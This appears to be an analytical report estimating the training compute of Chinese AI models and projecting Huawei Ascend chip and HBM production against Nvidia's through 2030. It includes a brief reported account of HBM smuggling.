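The 2.788 million hours cover only the final run. DeepSeek says they exclude its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek did not have to return to an earlier saved version during the final run, but the total would not include any attempts it had abandoned before that run.

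Experiments can use far more compute than the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared the compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later. That comparison produced the earlier finding that final runs used less than a quarter of research and development compute. If the final run accounted for a fifth of the compute DeepSeek used to develop V3, the total was about 14 million H800-hours, or more than nine months on the same 2,048 chips. DeepSeek's share may have been higher or lower than those of MiniMax and Z.ai.

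The figure also leaves out nearly all of the reinforcement learning that came later. DeepSeek used 5,000 H800-hours for V3's post-training, about 0.2% of the total. This stage was short partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models. The 5,000 hours don't appear to include training that R1 model.

Post-training has since become more elaborate. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, put each through reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all (*DeepSeek-V4*). Estimates based on pre-training tokens leave out all of this, so they probably miss more of the compute for a 2026 model than they did for V3.

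### Estimates for the leading models

The table applies the same formula to later models. D marks figures the developer disclosed, R marks figures others reported, and I marks figures inferred from other figures. All the compute estimates are inferred.

| Model | Date | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens | Chips | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671B / 37B (D) | 14.8T (D) | 2,048 H800 (D) | 3.3 × 10^24 |
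| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T / 32B (D) | 15.5T (D) | — | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1T / 32B (D) | about 30T, including K2's (D) | — | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3.5 | early 2026 | 397B (R) / — | — | — | 1–5 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | early 2026 | 744B (R) / — | — | — | 2–9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B (D) | 33T (D) | Huawei for part of training (R) | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | 1.6T / 48B (D) | over 35T (D) | over 50,000 Chinese chips (D) | 1.0 × 10^25 |
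| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B (D) | 35T (I) | Nvidia Blackwell (R) | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552B / 16B (D) | 45T (D) | — | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8T (D) / — | — | — | probably K3's plus a little |
| ByteDance, unreleased | — | 10T (R) / — | — | — | 8 × 10^25 if the rumor is true |

The estimates for DeepSeek and the two older Kimi models are the most reliable, because their developers published both inputs. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the K2 base on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

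The estimate of K3's training compute depends on a guess about its training data. Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of tokens, so Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 35 trillion, the same number as for LongCat-2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan. By the formula, training K3 would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations with 20 trillion tokens and about 3.1 × 10^25 with 50 trillion. Cunningham's figure is 2.4 × 10^25, slightly more than the formula gives for 35 trillion.

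On this estimate, Moonshot's pre-training compute grew about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3. That is faster than the fivefold annual growth at the frontier, though from a low base. DeepSeek's grew only threefold in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro.

K3.1 Pro has the same total size as K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* emphasizes progress in coding, 3D modeling and financial research. K3.1 Pro came three months after K3, so Moonshot most likely trained K3 further rather than starting from scratch.

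The ranges for Qwen and GLM are much rougher. They are based on total sizes from longform.social, a weak source, and on the assumptions that the models are about as sparse as DeepSeek's and were trained on 15 to 35 trillion tokens. TrendForce's *Kimi K3 Dominates Global Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 Max on August 3, 2026, but there is too little information about that model for a similar estimate.

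Zhipu seems to have gone most of 2026 without a larger pre-training run. GLM-5.4's base model has about 750 billion parameters, a quarter as many as GLM-5.5 and almost exactly as many as GLM-5. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base. If these four earlier models were all built on the same base, GLM-5.5 will be Zhipu's first big increase in pre-training since early in the year.

ByteDance's training compute is the hardest to estimate. *Chinese Open-Weight Frontier Compresses* (Park, 2026) mentions an unconfirmed pre-training run for a model with 10 trillion parameters, the top of the company's reported target range. If the model exists, is as sparse as K3 and is trained on 35 trillion tokens, the run would take about 8 × 10^25 operations. That would make it by far the largest known Chinese run, but far smaller than Grok 4's.

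### The chips behind Kimi and DeepSeek

Moonshot reportedly has access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, one of its investors. This number is unconfirmed, and how much compute the chips provide depends on their type. Twenty thousand H800s count as 20,000 H100e, but the same number of H20s count as only 3,000. With 20,000 H800s, each running at the throughput DeepSeek got per chip when training V3, Moonshot could have pre-trained K3 in about 37 days without using any chips abroad.

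Moonshot apparently had other chips as well. The American government says that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented foreign cloud capacity to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). It is unclear how many of these chips went into K3. The government has a stake in the matter, since it was tightening export controls at the time.

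In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents showing Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, or roughly 600 H100e. This would be important evidence of smuggling, but the chips would add very little computing power to a frontier training run.

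Moonshot plans to make Kimi K4 much larger than K3 and was looking for more Blackwells by late July, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). This helps explain why the company expected such a long delay if it lost its rented chips.

The best information about DeepSeek's chips comes from a transcript of a private investor meeting that leaked online. At the meeting, in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions for about four hours. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next funding round after the leak and that Liang was frustrated about it, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

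In it, Liang reportedly says that DeepSeek has an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he compares to 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. If they are all from Huawei's new Ascend 950 series, they come to about 8,000 H100e. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for serving users, but estimates that training takes eight or ten Ascends to match one GB300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips.

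Cunningham estimates that these 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of its post-training. DeepSeek could then keep whatever Nvidia chips it has for pre-training, which wouldn't need very many. At V3's speed, the original 2,048 H800s could have pre-trained V4-Pro in a little over five months, and 10,000 could have done it in about 33 days.

### The largest Chinese sites

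China also has much larger sites than these. The best documented is the Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its Ascend 910B and 910C chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

Epoch AI follows the construction through satellite images. It treats spinning cooling fans, water vapor above the towers, parked cars and similar signs as evidence that a building is operating. The first building opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Two more opened in May and August 2026, and a fourth should bring the site to 104,000 H100e around the end of December. The next will probably not open until February 2028.

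Li calls Sugon 8000, the 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou, the first fully Chinese cluster of its size. It fits in a hall of about 2,000 square meters and had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. The chip count is a poor guide to its computing power, because Chinese chips vary so much in performance. 100,000 chips would equal about 15,000 H100e if they performed like Alibaba's T-Head chips, and almost 50,000 if they performed like Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT.

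Li also says the cluster could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. Corvino estimated that serving Chinese users takes about 237,000 H100e, and 5–10% of that is 12,000 to 24,000. The comparison is crude because Corvino's figure includes work such as video recommendation and demand has grown since the spring. Still, it suggests that Sugon 8000 is nearer the low end and much less powerful than Horinger.

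| Cluster or allocation | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for V3 | 2,048 H800 | 2,048 | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek, from Huawei | about 16,000 Ascend | about 8,000 if all are 950s | Leaked transcript |
| Moonshot, through Alibaba | about 20,000 Nvidia | 3,000 if H20s, 20,000 if H800s | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Meituan, for LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000 Chinese | about 16,000 if Ascend 910Bs | Number disclosed, type inferred |
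| Sugon 8000 | 100,000 Chinese | perhaps 12,000–50,000 | State media, H100e inferred |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | Estimated from satellite images |

Horinger could in principle handle a much larger run than any in the first table. Even at half of V3's utilisation, its 81,000 H100e would perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, nearly five times K3's estimated pre-training. But the chips belong to Huawei rather than to a leading model developer, and they are of two types in separate zones of the campus. Customers probably share them, in which case none can train on all of them at once. The size of Chinese training runs therefore depends on who controls the chips as well as how many there are.

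This may be part of why DeepSeek and Zhipu want gigawatt-scale data centers of their own. Huxiu doesn't give their locations or opening dates. A gigawatt of Huawei chips would provide between 270,000 and 480,000 H100e at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Horinger's present and planned buildings.

It would also cost about $38 billion at Horinger's current cost per megawatt. DeepSeek's first funding round and the second it wanted total about 100 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion. The two companies will probably have to build in stages, borrow heavily or get partners to pay for the chips, so these sites are weak evidence about what either can train in the next year or two.

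### Compared with the largest American clusters and runs

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's owner, SpaceX. The Horinger cluster has 7% as much capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e.

The gap in time is about two years. A Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the world record in August 2024 with 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger reached in August 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

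Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, used 5 × 10^26 operations, about 23 times the estimated 2.2 × 10^25 for K3. Grok 4 came out a year before K3, and American developers have almost certainly trained larger models since, so the ratio between current models is probably higher. There is no good public figure for the largest American run of 2026. The K3 estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, and including it would narrow the gap somewhat.

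American developers also have far more compute left for work other than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centers hold about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as many as Zakaria counted in all of China. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined (Epoch AI).

In Kimi's own tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat every other model in the comparison, so using 23 times as much compute doesn't improve a model proportionally.

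### Trained on Chinese chips, or only running on them

Companies often announce that a model "supports" a Chinese chip. This usually means the chip can run the finished model, which is much easier than pre-training one. Hugging Face noted in 2025 that Chinese chips were already serving popular models and beginning to be used for training.

Of the models in the first table, LongCat-2.0 has the best-documented claim to pre-training on Chinese chips. Meituan hasn't named the chip, but it said that each one had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham notes that this rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, which have more memory. The description fits the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip.

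To work around these weaker chips, Meituan's engineers divided the training work across the cluster in six ways and arranged the chips in groups of up to 48 machines, with fast connections inside each group. Meituan says this layout raised pre-training speed by about 30%. It also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips, but outsiders can't check this claim.

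Cunningham estimates that Meituan's run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. This assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. On those numbers, each chip did about a fifth as much useful work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. Meituan hasn't published the run's duration or utilisation.

LongCat-2.0 shows that a Chinese company can complete a training run of about 10^25 operations without Nvidia chips. It is a weaker example of a frontier model trained that way, because it scores close to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on independent benchmarks.

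DeepSeek V4 runs on Huawei chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of its training. That could mean pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or making synthetic data. One reason to doubt that it was pre-training is that DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit format that the Ascend 910C doesn't support directly. The 950 series does, but those chips were only just arriving when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Cunningham concludes that nobody has established that V4 was pre-trained on Huawei chips, and thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

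K3 apparently depended on Nvidia chips, and there is no good evidence that K3.1 Pro was different. On November 17, 2026, the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads announced that it had adapted K3.1 Pro for training on its MTT S5000 chip, as reported in 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程完成Kimi K3.1 Pro训练适配* (2026). The company's software can load the model, divide it among chips and keep them synchronized while they update the parameters. Customers could use this to fine-tune K3.1 Pro. The adaptation does not mean that Moonshot trained the model on Moore Threads chips, since Moore Threads announced it after Moonshot had released the model.

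Training a model of K3's size entirely on Chinese chips looks feasible but slow. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish the pre-training in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. Including experiments and post-training, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year, and would probably have to design the model around the chips' weaknesses.

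## How much computing power Huawei can add by 2030

Huawei will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, many times what a developer would need to train a model like Kimi K3. But half of these chips are a version that Huawei didn't design for training, hundreds of customers want the rest, and many contain foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a stockpile that is nearly gone. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output will depend mainly on how fast Chinese companies can make HBM.

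### Dies, memory and packaging

Huawei designs the Ascend, but other companies supply its main parts, and the scarcest of them limits its output.

Getting processor dies used to be a serious problem for Huawei. American rules forbid TSMC to make them for Huawei, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, that Huawei got more than 2.9 million from TSMC anyway. Huawei relied on that stock through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC expanded. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's most advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into dies) a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, so they expected dies to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

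HBM is much scarcer. Before the American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks. Samsung alone sent seven million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. An Ascend 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

China's own HBM comes almost entirely from CXMT, its largest memory maker. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, CXMT could process about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but only about 5,000 of those were for HBM. They expect its HBM capacity to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

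Much of that silicon is wasted, because the eight or more dies in each HBM stack can crack, warp or bond badly. Wang and colleagues assume that about 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%.

CXMT doesn't have much commercial reason to hurry, either. A global shortage has made ordinary memory so expensive that the company's operating margin reached 70% in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect HBM production to grow anyway because they think the Chinese government will push for it, and state investors will hold well over 30% of the company even after the listing.

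Packaging looks like the smallest of Huawei's problems. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls restrict their tools less than SMIC's.

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. If all its HBM came from CXMT, they expected Huawei to make 250,000 to 300,000.

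### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates each source of memory separately, then calculates how many chips each source can support. The table shows its median estimates. The H100e figures for each type of chip are based on the chips' published speeds and add up to Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
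| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates the remaining stockpile by assuming that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million memory stacks and subtracting what Huawei has already used. That leaves enough for 280,000 910C chips. Huawei also used memory smuggled in 2025 in place of some of the stockpile, which leaves enough for another 150,000 chips.

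For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output. It also assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut the result by a factor of four.

The smuggling figure is the weakest, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, have allegedly helped smuggle HBM into China. Epoch AI estimates the amount by treating their unusually high revenue as payment for smuggled memory, at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

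The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. This match is only limited support, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a news report about Huawei's plans.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about one-seventh of the computing power, so the total computing power of its chips is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

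Huawei's 2026 output for training is even smaller, at about 500,000 H100e, if we exclude the 950PR. Huawei designed that chip for recommendation systems and for processing users' prompts, which need a lot of arithmetic but can run with slower memory.

Even that overstates the 910C's performance. The chip doesn't support 8-bit numbers directly, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16-bit speed. A developer who would run an H100 on 8-bit numbers gets only about half as much from a 910C as its rating suggests. On that basis, Huawei's 2026 output for training, across all its customers, is closer to 330,000 H100e.

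### Why the forecasts differ so much

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than the 805,000 it was making in 2025. Epoch AI expects nearly twice as many. Their estimates of the supply of Chinese HBM are similar, and Epoch AI thinks it will be enough for 240,000 chips. But Epoch AI's figures come partly from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

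The difference comes from the other memory. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no smuggling. They also considered slower kinds of memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory. Patel and colleagues were arguably right that such memory doesn't suit those models, but a count of finished chips doesn't reflect this.

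Huawei's targets have risen. In 2025 it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Since the 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these chips. The later target of 1.5 million finished chips is almost twice that. Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 910Cs is well below the original plan because Epoch AI doubts that Huawei has enough memory to make more.

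Lack of demand isn't limiting Huawei. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders.

### Other Chinese companies want the same memory

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and are increasing production. Epoch AI assumes that this competition will reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei, Cambricon and a few start-ups to be the main Chinese users of CXMT's HBM, but think all of them would prefer foreign HBM if they could get it. Alibaba's cloud business owns almost 4% of CXMT and is one of its most important customers, which may help Alibaba if memory stays scarce.

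Which Chinese company gets the HBM matters little for the country's total computing power. If CXMT gives a stack to Cambricon, Huawei makes fewer Ascends and Cambricon makes more of its own chips. Estimates of Huawei's output therefore understate China's. If the 35% of CXMT's HBM that Huawei doesn't get in 2028 went into chips as good as Huawei's, it would add about half a million H100e.

### The gap with Nvidia in 2028

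Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei could produce about a million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That is about eight times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026, but only slightly more than Huawei's total output for 2026, which still includes the 950PR and chips with foreign memory. Nvidia's output in 2028 would be close to 100 million H100e.

Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

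Usable HBM is the memory left after manufacturing losses. Compute per gigabyte is the arithmetic speed of each company's chips divided by their memory in gigabytes.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Compute produced | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

The 200-fold gap is much larger than the 25-fold gap in total output because it leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR.

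Epoch AI describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from memory to chip performance. Memory would still limit how many chips Huawei could make in 2028, since Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can get all the dies and packaging it needs. But Huawei would get a ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory as Nvidia gets. Huawei could get more computing power from its HBM by putting less of it on each chip, but it would then need more dies and might use up SMIC's capacity.

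The ninefold figure depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, an unreleased chip that Epoch AI expects to be Nvidia's main product in 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Early reports suggested a terabyte, but Nvidia is reportedly considering less because of the memory shortage. With a terabyte on each chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and the overall gap would be nearer 25-fold than 100-fold. That is within Epoch AI's uncertainty range, which goes down to just over 20-fold.

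The gap also looks smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. By that measure, Huawei's output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, rather than 1%. Bandwidth often limits how fast chips can serve users, so it is the better measure for much of that work, but pre-training depends more on arithmetic.

### The Ascend roadmap

In September 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). A year later the company brought part of the schedule forward. It now plans to release the Ascend 960DT, the version for training, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*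 (2026). ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that the 970 and 980 should arrive in 2028 and 2029.

| Chip | Release | H100e per chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 0.8 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 1 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
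| 970 | 2028 | 2 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | not published | not published | not published |

The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the 970's memory capacity comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

The 950 has a lower rating than the older 910C because Huawei made its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 950's are about 400 square millimeters, and SMIC will have to make most of them. On a less mature process, large dies are very wasteful, because one defect can ruin a whole die:

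share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. The same calculation gives 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's, so the 950's smaller die roughly doubles the working silicon Huawei gets from each wafer.

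Huawei can't get much of its planned improvement from smaller transistors. SMIC's leading process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei's 950 and 960 chips use the same SMIC process, and SMIC's next process, probably for the 970, should be only 20% denser.

But the 970 is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. If speed is proportional to the number of transistors, the 970 will need about 3.3 times as much silicon (4 ÷ 1.2). That is roughly 2,700 square millimeters, or six or seven dies of the 950's size in a package that now holds two. Better circuits or higher clock speeds would reduce that area a little, but most of the gain will have to come from packaging.

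Larger packages are harder to make because a packaging company has to join more dies and memory stacks without a fault. Each failure also wastes more of these expensive parts. Nvidia is also moving to larger packages, with denser dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 970 to roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and reports that folding has raised their transistor density by 54%. Stacking is harder for AI chips, which have larger dies and produce far more heat. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-die stacks would contain two working dies if the dies were the size of a phone chip, but only about 1% would if each die were 800 square millimeters. The first Ascend chip with stacked processor dies, the 990, is due in 2030, two years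 after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies.

### Linking thousands of weak chips

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each system has the full 384 chips, they amount to about 300,000 H100e.

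The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system planned for 2026, but that system is a single rack, and customers can buy as many racks as they can afford and supply with electricity. A full SuperPoD provides about 4,100 H100e of computing power.

Such a large system lets many chips share one job over fast connections. This suits sparse mixture-of-experts models well because their experts exchange short messages. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* reports that each chip in a CloudMatrix 384 can process 6,688 prompt tokens or generate 1,943 output tokens per second, which the consultancy considers better than an H100 on similar work.

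The disadvantage is that distant chips have to communicate through shared links. In a CloudMatrix 384 or an Nvidia rack, all the chips can use their full bandwidth at once. In a SuperPoD, data passes through several layers, from racks of 64 chips to groups of 1,024 and then to the full 8,192, and congestion can slow it at any of them, so software has to keep closely related work on neighboring chips. Such a system also needs far more switches and optical parts, which use extra power and can fail. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much bandwidth two distant chips get.

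Huawei's own figures suggest that some performance is lost in training. Xu said the SuperPoD would have a peak of 8,000 petaFLOPS, 27 times that of the 384-chip system, but would train models only 17 times as fast. Part of the difference may arise because the SuperPoD's peak is for 8-bit numbers and the 384-chip system's is for 16-bit numbers, and not every step of training can use 8-bit numbers.

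In September 2026 Huawei announced a system of up to 4,096 Ascend 960s. By TechNode's figures, it matches the peak speed of the 8,192-chip SuperPoD with half as many chips, each twice as fast. It is much smaller than the 15,488-chip system Xu announced for the 960 a year earlier.

Huawei says its largest clusters can support up to a million processors. That figure describes how many chips the network can connect, since a million chips would be two thirds of everything the company makes in 2026. The clusters that customers build are smaller. In November 2026, the first cluster with the 950DT began work in a southern coastal city, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster, which is meant for foreign customers, has at most 7,500 of these chips if each costs around $20,000,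 as Epoch AI assumes.

### CANN and the failed R2 run

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, came out in 2018 but is still much harder to use. The best-known failure involves R2, the planned successor to DeepSeek's R1. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascends and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

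Software can improve performance as much as a new generation of hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

There are reasons to expect CANN to improve. Huawei has open-sourced many of CANN's components and redesigned the 950 to run code written in a style closer to Nvidia's. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to find and report the bugs, which is partly how CUDA improved. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, pre-trained on what were probably older Ascends, suggests that developers can pre-train models on Huawei's chips despite the R2 failure. But AsiaOne reports that Huawei counts only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips.

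DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again, using the Ascend 950 as its main hardware for training V5 in 2027 (DIGITIMES, *News tagged Ascend*, 2026). If that works, it will be much better evidence than anything so far that a leading Chinese developer can pre-train models without Nvidia.

### The Ascend 960DT may depend on smuggled memory

The early release of the 960DT looks less impressive because the chip may depend on memory that American rules bar Samsung and SK Hynix from selling to China. Huawei has told some customers that the chip will use mostly memory from these two companies, and has asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026).

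The report describes how smugglers get around the rules, which ban exports of HBM on its own but restrict packaged chips based on their processors. One smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in a data center. Packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach good HBM to them, and the packages are shipped legally to Hong Kong. Couriers then take them across the border in luggage and car trunks, and workshops in mainland China melt the solder, remove the memory and throw away the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp on the way.

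The report relies largely on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules. But the report fits what Wang and colleagues heard in June about re-exports through third countries, and similar reports about CoAsia and Faraday date back to 2025.

A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. A worldwide memory shortage explains some of the increase, but buyers wouldn't pay that much if CXMT could supply them. If a unit is one stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, the price is $110 to $170 per gigabyte. Eight of the larger stacks would supply the 960DT's 288 gigabytes and cost about $32,000, more than Epoch AI's assumed price for an entire 950DT.

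This also affects Epoch AI's smuggling estimates. If distributors have raised their prices too, the same suspicious revenue represents less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips for 2026 may be too high. Epoch AI considers an extreme case for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, which would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds this implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte. At the Shenzhen price, it would cost about $300 billion or more.

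Huawei is working on its own HBM. In February 2027 it will present a design with twice as many data connections as the current HBM4 standard, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). More connections would mean higher bandwidth, but Huawei lacks large-scale HBM production, and a conference paper is little evidence that anyone can make this design in large numbers.

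### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is much rougher than its estimates for 2026 and 2028. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to process 1.4 million wafers of memory a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI deliberately assumes more:

1. Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month.
2. They use 30% of them for HBM, or 600,000 a month, about 18 times as many as at the end of 2026.
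3. Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with four times the computing power of the 960 and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei hasn't published the 980's specifications, so these figures are guesses.

Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but more than the roughly 10 million H100e that the Chinese government wants the whole country to have by 2030.

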